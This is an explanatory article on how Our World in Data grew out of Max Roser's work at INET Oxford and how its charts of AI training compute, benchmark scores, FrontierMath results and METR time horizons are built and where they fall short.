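# Our World in Data: its origins at INET Oxford and its data on artificial intelligence

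## How did Our World in Data begin, and what did INET Oxford contribute?

Our World in Data is a free online publication about large global problems such as poverty, disease, hunger, climate change and war. The economist Max Roser founded it and still edits it. A British charity, Global Change Data Lab, owns and publishes the site, and researchers at the University of Oxford write much of its content. The site has topic pages, which gather the charts and writing on one subject, as well as longer articles and short notes called "data insights". By its own count, it has more than 14,000 interactive charts and data tools, and anyone can copy or embed the charts under a Creative Commons licence. Most of the underlying data comes from outside bodies such as the World Health Organization, the United Nations and the World Bank.

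To make a chart, the team loads a provider's figures into a central database, and the site's own software, Grapher, draws the graph or map. On a page behind the chart, the staff credit the provider and explain what they did to the numbers. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*, for instance, uses figures from Microsoft, and the notes explain that a simple average of the countries will not reproduce the world total. A chart on the site, whether about AI or child mortality, is therefore about as good as the figures that went into it.

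### A book planned in Brazil

The project began before its connection with Oxford. In a history he wrote for Our World in Data (2019), Roser dates the start to 2011, when he was working in Brazil and began planning a book on the world's big problems. On the *About* page of his personal website, he says he was at a research institute in Rio de Janeiro towards the end of his studies, when he was writing a doctorate on the causes of income inequality.

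His motive was partly personal. He had grown up believing that war, hunger and poverty were all getting worse, and he learned from economic history that in many respects they were not. He was angry that he had never learned this from years of schooling and news. He began collecting data and research for the book, and over the next few years the collection grew to many thousands of datasets, charts and publications.

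In early 2012 Roser moved to Oxford to work on inequality with Sir Tony Atkinson, an economist who had studied inequality and poverty for decades. That summer he showed Atkinson the outline of the book he was planning. Roser recalls that Atkinson was quite bothered by a typing error he had found in a table of his own 2008 book on earnings in rich countries. Atkinson said he could have corrected it if he had published online. An online publication could also keep up with new research and reach many more people. Later that year Roser turned to building a website instead, and he never finished his book.

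Roser and the economist Sir David Hendry credited Atkinson with a large share of the idea. He "developed the original idea together with Max", they wrote in their final report on the project's first grant, the Nuffield Foundation's *Online meta-database and data visualisation of long-term social, economic and environmental trends* (2019). This is slightly at odds with the account of a book planned in Brazil the year before, but the two accounts agree if "the original idea" means the online publication. Roser brought the plan to survey the world's problems with data to Oxford, and the decision to publish the work online came out of his talks with Atkinson.

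Roser built the site slowly because he had to teach himself web programming as he went. He considered perhaps 200 or 300 names for it. In the summer of 2013 he put up a first version behind a password and showed it to a few friends. It had 202 visitors in its first year. He opened the site to the public in May 2014, and over the next six months it drew about 20,000 visitors a month, far more than he had expected.

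These steps explain why sources give different launch dates. Some reference works give May 2013, which matches neither event in Roser's history and probably combines the year of the private site with the month of the public launch. The Oxford Martin School, the part of the university where the research team now works, dates the founding to 2011, when Roser started collecting material. But the School's staff described the project as two years old in February 2017 and three years old in February 2018, in news items that would put its beginning at about the time of the first grant. May 2014, the date of the public launch, is the best date for the publication as readers know it.

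### What INET Oxford gave

The Institute for New Economic Thinking at Oxford was new when Roser arrived. The Oxford Martin School (2012) announced it that April as a joint venture with a New York foundation, also called the Institute for New Economic Thinking, which the financier George Soros had started. The centre had a five-year budget of more than $25 million and over 40 academics. It grew out of an economic modelling programme that the foundation was already funding at Oxford. Atkinson belonged to that programme, according to the World Economic Forum's *Tony Atkinson*.

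INET Oxford first contributed by giving Roser a post to study inequality. The Breakthrough Institute's *Max Roser* lists his title there as James Martin Fellow in Economic Modelling. The Oxford Martin School's *Our World in Data* (2014), which introduced the website a few weeks after its launch, described its creator as a fellow researching income inequality and inclusive growth. Roser also recalls that the university's Department of Economics hired him as a postdoctoral researcher in early 2013, so INET Oxford was not his only tie to the university.

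INET Oxford also gave Roser a place to work in its offices at Eagle House, which he calls the publication's home during these years. He remains grateful for the freedom he had there and the company of other researchers.

Roser writes that the website itself had no financial or institutional support at first. He built it at night and on weekends, and funded it by guiding bicycle tours in Poland, Portugal, France and elsewhere. He worked on it alone for several years. He thought of it as a private project until Atkinson suggested that a research team at the university could publish its work there, much as other academics publish in journals.

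Hendry, who was Roser's boss at INET Oxford and had earlier chaired the economics department, turned that suggestion into an application. In November 2013 the two applied to the Nuffield Foundation, a London charity that funds social research, with Hendry as principal investigator and Roser as joint applicant. Hendry's standing presumably helped, since Roser was then a junior researcher whose website almost nobody had seen, but the foundation turned them down about half a year later. Roser rewrote the application and they tried again. Just before Christmas 2014 they learned that they had won £75,883 for December 2014 to November 2015.

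The funding was small, a little over £6,000 a month, and most of it paid for staff. Zdenek Hynek, a web developer, started in May 2015, and two research assistants, Lindsay Lee and Mohamed Nagdy, followed in July. Hynek built the first version of Grapher, a charting tool. Until then, every chart had needed its own spreadsheet and page of hand-written code, and updating it meant redoing much of that work. With Grapher, an author could upload data to a shared database and choose a type of chart, and the software would produce it. In their report to the foundation, Hendry and Roser called the tool "the very heart of the publication", and the site still runs on a later version of it.

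Our World in Data has shown where its numbers come from since its early days. Each article then had a section on data quality and links to the most important original sources, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Our world in data*. The site had around 1,500 visitors a day at that stage.

When the online magazine Quartz gave its "Chart of the Year" award to a graph from Our World in Data showing the share of people in poverty over two centuries, INET Oxford (2015) announced that "INET Oxford's Max Roser" had won. The institute could fairly claim some of the credit, because it had given Roser a post, an office and a senior colleague willing to put his name to a grant application. But the book plan predated this support, and Roser built the first site himself, without pay.

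### Donors, foundations and a charity

The Nuffield money ran out at the end of 2015. In some months, Roser had already paid his colleagues out of his own pocket. Lee and Nagdy left for other jobs, and a joint application with the Royal Statistical Society for more Nuffield funding failed. James Beshara, a reader who had founded the crowdfunding company Tilt, then started a campaign called "Save OurWorldInData.org", and within two weeks 139 people gave $26,086. In their report, Hendry and Roser put the number of donors at more than 180, presumably because gifts kept arriving after those two weeks.

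The Gates Foundation gave larger sums. Its entry for the first grant, *University of Oxford* (2016), shows $349,142 committed in August 2016 for 22 months, but Roser remembers a one-year grant, and the Oxford Martin School (2017) announced $350,000 for work lasting until the end of that year. This was the first funding that let Roser plan more than a few months ahead. The foundation had made a second grant, of almost $1.8 million, by February 2018. The German businesswoman Susanne Klatten gave another £620,128, which INET Oxford reported as support for the tools and the database.

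Over the same period the project passed from INET Oxford to the wider Oxford Martin School. This was a modest change, because INET Oxford is a research centre within the School and Roser belonged to both for a time. *Authors and Supporting Institutions* (Atkinson, Hasell and colleagues, 2017) lists him as a Senior Research Fellow at the institute and a Project Director at the School.

The team probably became a programme of its own during 2017, at first under the name Our World in Data. The Oxford Martin School's announcement in February 2017 referred only to "Oxford Martin School academics", but a year later the School's *Our World in Data receives research grant to further work* (2018) called Our World in Data an "Oxford Martin programme". By June 2019 the group had its present title, the Oxford Martin Programme on Global Development, and Roser still directs it.

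A university programme suited the researchers better than it suited the web developers, whose work was to build and run a publication. Sir Charles Godfray, the School's director, suggested creating a separate non-profit where the developers could maintain the site and its tools. Roser and his colleagues began setting it up in 2018 and called it Global Change Data Lab. Hendry, who had led the Nuffield application at INET Oxford, was one of its three founding trustees, with the economists Wendy Carlin and Stefano Caria. Our World in Data's *Board of Trustees* describes the Oxford researchers as the scientific contributors, while the charity owns, publishes and maintains the website and the data tools.

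Y Combinator, a start-up incubator that takes a few non-profits, accepted the new organisation, and the team spent the first months of 2019 in Silicon Valley. From 2020 much of the team's work was on the pandemic. The staff seldom compile global figures themselves, but they built databases of Covid-19 tests and then of vaccinations. By April 2021 the vaccination database covered 169 countries, and the World Health Organization was among its users. Our World in Data's readership grew enormously, and the Oxford Martin School's *Global Challenges, Groundbreaking Solutions* now puts it at around 100 million users a year.

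Money was still a worry, and Roser calls fundraising the worst part of his job. In July 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried financed through his companies, offered Our World in Data $7.5 million. According to Financial Advisor, the grant was to pay for tracking changes in living standards, the effects of Covid-19 and other trends that bear on humanity's long-term prospects. In November, while FTX was collapsing, Roser told Fortune (2022) that Our World in Data had applied for the money but that the charity's trustees had rejected it after due diligence and other checks. He added that the organisation had received nothing from the fund and would not do so. FTX therefore did not fund the articles on artificial intelligence that began to appear a few weeks later.

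### The start of the work on AI

Roser's team published its first two articles on AI in December 2022, a short history of the technology on the 6th and an appeal to the public to take an interest in it on the 15th. Edouard Mathieu, Charlie Giattino, Veronika Samborska and Max Roser wrote the topic page that followed, *Artificial Intelligence*, which is dated 2023. Mathieu and Giattino had worked with Roser on the pandemic databases. The four say that decisions about AI lie with "a small group of entrepreneurs and engineers", and that they want to help more of society take part. Roser says he started Our World in Data for a similar reason, because research on big problems exists but reaches too few people.

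INET Oxford was not directly involved in this. It contributed mainly from 2012 to about 2017. The early site's method of using Grapher to chart data that other people had gathered carried over.

For AI, those other people are mainly the staff of Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, the hardware that runs them and their test results. Much of its data concerns training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a computer system performs while training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Because the totals are large, the charts often use the petaFLOP, or 10^15 FLOP. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP has therefore taken a billion petaFLOP. To measure what a model can do, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks on which they score and compare AI systems.

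## How does it chart technology and AI training compute over the long run?

*Technology over the long run* (Roser, 2023), published in February, two months after the first AI articles, shows the history of technology as a spiral. It begins with the first stone tools, 3.4 million years ago. Each turn stands for 200,000 years, and twelve turns go by before people control fire. Roser unrolled the last 12,000 years into a line, which he stretched further from 1800 onwards to make room for the inventions. Agriculture, writing and the wheel came thousands of years apart, while the Wright brothers' first flight and the first moon landing were 66 years apart, close enough that many people lived through both.

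Roser argues that people tend to underestimate how different the future could be. For most of history people grew old with the technologies of their childhood, but recent generations have seen things they could not have imagined when they were young. He thinks AI could speed up technological change further, because intelligence drives innovation. Changes that now take decades might then happen within a year.

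The history of technology is a good reason not to dismiss a forecast only because it sounds strange. But it can't be used to predict when something will happen, and it is a poor guide to any single technology. Someone who extrapolated from the 66 years of flight before 1969 would have been badly wrong, because the last moonwalk was in 1972 and airliners fly no faster now than they did then. Roser also chose which inventions to draw, and far more is known about those of the last two centuries than about those of the Stone Age, so the spiral can't be used to measure the rate of progress. His point about AI is a separate hypothesis, which can't be tested against the timeline because no earlier invention on it could take over the work of inventing.

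### Learning curves and INET Oxford

For some technologies with measurable prices, the site does use research from INET Oxford. In Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, Roser explains Wright's law, under which the price falls by the same percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. The price of solar panels fell from $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, while the world's installed capacity doubled about 21 times. Roser puts the fall at 20% per doubling, an average from many studies. In a footnote he also miscalculates the fall per doubling as 19.3% from the 1976 and 2019 figures, which imply about 24%.

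Roser describes a 2016 paper by Doyne Farmer and François Lafond as central to this field. It examines how predictable technological progress is, and Our World in Data's chart *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* plots its data. Roser also relies on Farmer and Lafond, with Diana Greenwald, for the question of whether rising production causes prices to fall. Falling prices might instead cause production to rise, because cheap goods sell better. In the Second World War, however, armies ordered weapons because they needed them, and prices still fell as production grew.

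The research group RethinkX attributes this wartime study to researchers at INET Oxford. RethinkX says growing production explained about half of the fall in costs, and unspecified factors that changed over time explained the rest. Roser mentions only the part due to production.

Wright's law relates technological progress to production, while Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, relates it to time. The chart of AI training compute also uses time, plotting compute against the date, so readers can see how fast compute grew but not why.

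### The dataset behind the compute chart

The chart began with data from Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), who recorded the training compute of 123 milestone systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. Their series starts in 1952. They found that compute doubled every 21.3 months before 2010 (range 17 to 29 months) and every 5.6 months from 2010 to 2022.

They also saw signs of a separate trend among the very largest models, starting in late 2015 with the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Compute for these models doubled more slowly, about every 9.9 months. But this estimate came from only 16 models, which they had picked by intuition, and they were not confident that the distinction was real. Earlier studies used even fewer models and got very different results. One found a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018, and another found more than two years for 2018 to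 2020.

Roser used the dataset in Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022), where he also cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra based on the same kind of trend. Each circle on his chart is one AI system, with its date on the horizontal axis and its training compute on the vertical axis. The vertical axis is logarithmic, and each grid line marks 100 times as much compute as the one below. A doubling always takes up the same height, so steady exponential growth makes a straight line and faster growth makes a steeper one. On a linear axis, earlier systems would all appear close to zero next to the newest models.

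Several of the dataset's creators worked at Epoch AI, which now maintains it and tracks more than 3,700 models. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, the version of the chart online in early December 2026, covers only the ones that Epoch AI marks as notable. To qualify, a model must meet at least one of five criteria:

- it improved on the state of the art
- it attracted many citations
- it had more than a million monthly users
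- it was historically significant
- it cost more than a million dollars to train.

The cost criterion selects directly for large training runs, and few early systems could have met it, so it may make growth look a little steeper than it was among AI models in general. The chart also omits notable models that have no compute figure.

### How Epoch AI finds the compute figures

Epoch AI's staff enter the developer's figure for a model's training compute if one has been published. Otherwise they prefer to calculate the number of operations from the model's design and training data. A common rule of thumb for language models is to multiply the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, and then by six. Google trained its language model PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, on 780 billion tokens. The rule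 gives about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2.5 billion petaFLOP, the figure Roser used.

Epoch AI can also estimate training compute from the hardware. In one of its examples, a developer discloses a training run on 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 45 days. Each chip can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, so at full speed the run would come to about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% of full speed, the total is 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 30% it is 3.5 × 10^25. Epoch AI's staff have to assume this percentage, so they prefer to count operations.

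When Epoch AI knows only the cost of training, it estimates the hardware from the budget. When it knows very little, it may estimate the compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of other models. Points estimated this way cannot be evidence that more compute brings better scores, because Epoch AI inferred the compute from the scores.

Epoch AI also labels each model by how sure it is of the figures, and each label has a 90% confidence interval.

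| Label | Typical basis | 90% bounds | Range for a model listed at 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Specific technical details from a reliable source | ±3x | 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | A detailed leak, or the size of a data centre | ±10x | 10^24 to 10^26 |
| Speculative | The compute of other models with similar abilities | ±31x | 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26 |

Each model has a single label for how certain its compute, parameter and training data figures are, and that label reflects the least certain of the three. Some compute figures are therefore more certain than their labels indicate.

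Our World in Data's own contribution is its presentation of these numbers, which improved during 2026. In the version archived in April, *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* noted only that the estimates came with "some uncertainty". By December the staff had added Epoch AI's bounds and a way to colour the models by the source of the figure. Our World in Data counts a model as "Reported by the developer" if Epoch AI's methods for it include a developer's report, and as "Estimated by Epoch AI" otherwise.

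The distinction matters most for recent models. The big AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

### How much an error matters

The chart records the long trend well. AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, took 470 petaFLOP to train, and PaLM took 2.5 billion petaFLOP ten years later. Training compute therefore grew 5.3 million times, or a little over 22 doublings, at one doubling every 5.4 months. In the Our World in Data footnote where he calculates this, Roser lists PaLM at 2.7 billion petaFLOP but divides 2.5 billion by 470. Using 2.7 billion would change the doubling time by less than a day.

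A much larger error would not change the broad picture. If the PaLM figure were ten times too high, the doubling time would be 6.3 months, and if it were ten times too low, 4.7 months. These figures exaggerate the effect because the calculation uses only two models. In a line fitted to about 100 models spread evenly over twelve years, a tenfold error in the newest one would shift the doubling time by little more than a day. Errors in the same direction are more serious because they do not cancel out. If Epoch AI had overestimated the compute used for most recent models, the upper end of the line would be too steep.

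The chart is much less reliable for comparing two recent models, so it is unsuitable for ranking this year's. Suppose one model is listed at 10^25 FLOP and another at 5 × 10^25, both labeled "likely". If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, there is about a one in five chance that the model with the lower figure took more compute. A tenfold error equals about 18 months of growth at the pace from AlexNet to PaLM.

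The site's articles differ slightly on how fast training compute grew before 2010. In 2022 Roser gave a doubling time of roughly 20 months before 2010 and about six months since. *Scaling up* (2025), by Veronika Samborska, gives roughly two years for the earlier period and the same six months for the later one. From 1952 to 2010, a doubling every 20 months would multiply compute by about 30 billion, and a doubling every 24 months by about 540 million. The trend that Sevilla and colleagues fitted rises by a factor of nearly 7 billion, between the two. They had only 19 models from before 2010, so either rounding is defensible.

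The six-month figure also fits Samborska's other numbers. She writes that since 2010 the number of parameters has doubled about every year and the amount of training data every nine to ten months. If compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by data, it should double every 5.1 to 5.5 months.

### Larger systems or better methods?

Samborska describes the path to recent AI as "more about building larger systems than making scientific breakthroughs". By January 2025 the largest training run had reached 50 billion petaFLOP, which would take a single high-end graphics card about 45,000 years. Larger models could do things that smaller ones could not, such as adding three-digit numbers.

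This shows that AI systems became larger and more capable at the same time, but it does not measure how much of the improvement came from size. Roser had listed compute, data and algorithms as the three factors behind AI's abilities. He had also noted that the compute needed for a given level of performance was falling exponentially. Samborska lists data, parameters and compute as her three factors, and says little about algorithms.

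Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two causes. Three of the five researchers work at Epoch AI. They first used the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to give each model a single capability score. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they looked at families of models that a developer had trained in different sizes with the same algorithms and data. Any remaining improvement among the leading models had to come from b.

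They had enough data for only three families, all from Meta's LLaMA series. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. On these figures, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. But the result depends heavily on k, and estimates across the three families ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement.

These numbers allow a rough test of Samborska's claim. If compute doubles every six months, it grows fourfold a year, which adds 0.168 × ln 4, or about 0.23 points of capability. Better methods add about 0.30. Using the k from LLaMA 2 alone, compute adds slightly more than methods, at 0.28 against 0.26. Using the k from LLaMA 3.1, methods add much more, at 0.40 against 0.17, though Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of that family's results. On this evidence, compute and methods contributed similar amounts, and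 nobody can say with confidence which contributed more.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Ho and colleagues use "algorithmic progress" to mean anything that lowers the compute needed for a given result, including better training data and many small refinements. Samborska was writing about breakthroughs, and progress can be fast without them. Even so, her article came out just as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were taking the lead. Every model that advanced the frontier in the year after September 2024 was a reasoning model, and Ho and colleagues count the change as a notable algorithmic improvement.

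Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. As chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Jared Kaplan has seen figures that outsiders can only estimate. He reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high.

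If the largest training run had kept doubling every six months from Samborska's figure, it would have reached about 7 × 10^26 FLOP by December 2026. Anthropic was therefore advancing the frontier with less than a seventh of that. Other companies may have trained larger models, so the trend in the chart may still hold. Kaplan gave no figures for individual models, and "most" allows for exceptions. In the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov suggested that the largest Claude models probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, but he also halved an earlier guess about the hardware behind another group of Claude models.

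OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its reasoning model o3 in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Yet o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's capability index and GPT-4.5 scored 137, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Ho and colleagues also rank o3 well above GPT-4.5. o3's lead came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers.

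The effects of compute and methods are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. Ho and colleagues had to assume that this effect was absent because they lacked the data to test for it. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that finding better methods also takes compute, since researchers must run experiments to learn which ideas work. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

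Samborska was right that scaling works. In all three LLaMA families, more compute with the same methods produced a more capable model. Her stronger claim, that size mattered more than new ideas, was uncertain when she made it and looks wrong for the two years since. The training-compute chart cannot test this claim because it covers only the compute used to train each model, not the compute used in earlier experiments.

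## How do its charts of AI capability work, and how current are they?

Our World in Data mostly charts benchmark scores to show what AI systems can do. The best-known of these charts, *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*, puts twelve benchmarks on a common scale, with the human score on each set to zero. When a line rises above zero, an AI system has outscored the people who took that benchmark.

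### The chart with humans at zero

The computer scientist Douwe Kiela and his colleagues published the original graph in *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) to show that AI systems now reached human scores on benchmarks within a few years, where they had once taken decades. They argued that researchers needed tests that keep changing, and presented a website where people write questions that fool a model but not another person. Others used the graph as a quick way to show how fast AI was progressing. In 2023 Kiela and three co-authors published an updated version in *Plotting Progress in AI*, a blog post for the company Contextual AI. Our World in Data takes its figures from that post.

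To put different benchmarks on one scale, they convert every score with the same formula, which Our World in Data multiplies by 100:

plotted value = 100 × (score − human score) / |starting score − human score|

The starting score is the best baseline result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. The charts always place it at −100 and the human score at 0. The table applies the formula to two hypothetical benchmarks.

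| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 40 | 80 |
| Human score | 90 | 90 |
| A score of 85 plots at | −10 | −50 |
| A five-point gain moves the line by | 10 | 50 |
| A perfect score of 100 plots at | +20 | +100 |

The same five-point gain looks five times as big on benchmark B, because AI systems were already close to the human score when that benchmark was released. A line's steepness therefore depends on how far below the human score AI started, as well as on progress. Heights above zero are just as hard to compare, since +20 could be a perfect score on one benchmark and only slightly better than humans on another.

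Roser also cautioned, in an endnote to his history of AI for Our World in Data, that how fast a line rises on the chart depends partly on when testing began. Handwriting and speech recognition took more than a decade to approach human scores, while newer lines took only a few years. Researchers could have started testing language understanding much earlier, and its line would then have risen much more slowly.

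The human scores are also unreliable. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined how researchers had measured human performance on several benchmarks, including SuperGLUE, a set of ten English language tasks. The best systems had beaten humans on six of the ten. On most of the tasks, though, the human score came from only 100 questions, while the AI systems answered the full test set. On one task the crowdworkers earned an average of $3.60 an hour, which may have given them little reason to be careful.

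Some of the official answers were wrong too. One question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. According to the passage, shower gel works fine as a shampoo, but the official answer is "true". A careful reader is marked wrong, while an AI system can match the official answer by picking up on accidental patterns in the data. Another flaw raises the human score. On many tasks the researchers took a majority vote of five people, which is usually more accurate than one person's answer.

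Small errors in the human score matter most when the starting score was high. On benchmark B, a model that scores 92 plots at +20 with a human score of 90, but it would plot at −20 if more careful people had scored 95.

### Labels and real abilities

Our World in Data's staff gave each benchmark an everyday label. MMLU, which has questions from many subjects, became "General knowledge tests". HellaSwag, in which a model predicts how a scenario continues, became "Predictive reasoning", and SuperGLUE became "Nuanced language interpretation". The labels help readers who have never heard of these benchmarks. The staff list all of them on the page behind the chart.

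But each label names a broad ability, and its line shows results on only one test. "Math problem-solving" is GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. On MathQA, another set of maths questions in ordinary language, the best systems that Declerck and colleagues knew of in 2023 scored only 54.2%, against 87% for humans. Using MathQA under the same label would have made AI look much worse at maths at the time. The tests behind the two language labels were in English, which the labels don't show. On XTREME, which covered dozens of languages, humans still beat AI systems on every task.

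Roser warned that AI models can fail in surprising ways outside these tests. For example, Kiela and colleagues reported that some models scored over 90% on two standard tests of whether one statement follows from another, but could not get above 50% on the later rounds of a new version, for which people had written questions to fool such models. The new version is a harsh test, designed to expose weaknesses rather than measure typical performance. Still, a model that understood the task as well as its scores on the standard tests implied should not have done so badly.

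### Data that end in 2023

The chart's data run from 1998 to 2023. Our World in Data last updated it on 2 April 2024 and still had it online in December 2026, with the next update due on 3 January 2027. The metadata file, Our World in Data's *Test scores of the AI relative to human performance* (2024), gives an update interval of 365 days. By that schedule, the update was about 20 months late in December 2026. In a 2023 post for Contextual AI, Kiela and his co-authors called their own graph from two years earlier "hopelessly outdated".

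Many of the benchmarks were already almost too easy to be useful by then. AI systems had caught up with humans on GLUE within a year, and on SuperGLUE even faster. Contextual AI's post described HellaSwag as basically solved. Only BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks on which models had done badly, still left them much room to catch up.

Kiela and his co-authors spoke of saturation once AI systems started to pass the human score. In the stricter sense, a benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score so high that it can no longer be used to distinguish them, which can happen well after they pass humans. On one SuperGLUE task, humans scored 81.8 and the best of the five leading systems scored 89.6, so even that system still had some room to improve. Most of the chart's twelve lines have so little room left that adding results from 2026 would probably reveal little, and harder benchmarks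 would improve the chart more than newer scores.

Another capability chart, Our World in Data's *ImageNet*, has no line for human performance and plots how often an AI system correctly identifies what is in a picture on its first guess. It avoids the problems of the formula, but it is also old, and in April 2026 it still used data from July 2024.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI's role

Our World in Data also charts results on FrontierMath, a much harder test, using data from Epoch AI, which created the test. Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes the problems as expert-level, and software can check the answers. A model's score is the share of problems it solves, so it does not depend on how well a group of crowdworkers did.

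OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark, which is used to test its models. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 core problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would get only the problems. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal its involvement and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know about the arrangement, and Epoch AI accepted that it should have been more open with them.

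None of this shows that OpenAI used the solutions to improve its scores, and Epoch AI is free to test any company's models and publish the results. But OpenAI had access that its rivals lacked, so a narrow lead for one of its models is weak evidence that the model is better at mathematics.

The 50 problems with secret solutions are too few to detect a small advantage from access to the other solutions. If a model solves about half of all the problems and the two sets are equally hard, its scores on the 50 and on the other 250 could easily differ by ten percentage points by chance. Only a gap of about 15 points or more would be good evidence that access to the solutions had helped.

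### From 20 minutes to 27 hours

In May 2025 Our World in Data published *The length of software tasks AI systems can do on their own*, a data insight with results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR rates tasks by how long they take skilled people. Before 2023 the best AI systems could only do tasks that take people around 10 seconds, such as picking the right file. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could do tasks that take people 20 minutes, such as fixing small bugs in code, with an 80% success rate. The chart covers 170 tasks, and Our World in Data warns that it is unclear how far the results apply elsewhere.

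To get these figures, METR pays people with relevant experience to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI system on the tasks several times and fits a curve showing how the system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve passes through those percentages.

A time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an AI system can work on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people in the study had little background on each task, like new employees, so they probably took longer than someone who already knew the project.

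GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons have become much longer since the data insight came out. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In December 2026, Our World in Data's insight still stated that the best AI systems "today" can do tasks of 20 minutes or more.

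The 20-minute time horizon is for an 80% success rate and the 27-hour one is for 50%, so the two figures don't show that the horizon grew 81-fold. METR found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that its 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as its 50% horizons. For o3, METR's 50% figure was 1 hour and 32 minutes, as the forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. A later version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, puts it at around 110 minutes.

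The 50% horizon has increased 18-fold, from 1 hour and 32 minutes to 27 hours. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth as long, it would now be between five and six hours, about 16 times the figure in the data insight. Both comparisons are rough because METR has also added harder tasks. According to the insight, AI systems might do tasks that take people days within the next few years. Counting a day as eight hours of work, they reached that point in 18 months at a 50% success rate, but probably haven't yet at 80%.

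Very long horizons are also hard to measure. METR warned that its earlier set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast Roser cited in 2022, now works at METR. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that one Claude model had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's test was also close to saturation, because the model could do so many of the tasks that few were left to show its limits.

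The trend seems more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the results with different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

METR's 27-hour figure applies to tasks whose answers are easy to check. Its staff also asked models to design new tests of AI, which takes more judgement, and found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

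### Combining benchmarks

Epoch AI has a different way to deal with saturation. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines about 40 benchmarks, using the capability scores of Ho and colleagues. To calculate these, they also give each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. In its simplest form, the model is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

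Suppose two models have capabilities of 3 and 4, and two benchmarks both have a slope of 2. On an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 1, the models should score 98.2% and 99.8%, which are too close to tell the models apart. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 3, they should score 50% and 88%. If enough models have taken both benchmarks, researchers can work out how much harder the second benchmark is. They can then compare an old model that took only the easy benchmark with a new one that took only the hard benchmark.

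Epoch AI found that the best score on the index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. Non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year. The human-baseline chart doesn't show this change because its data end in 2023.

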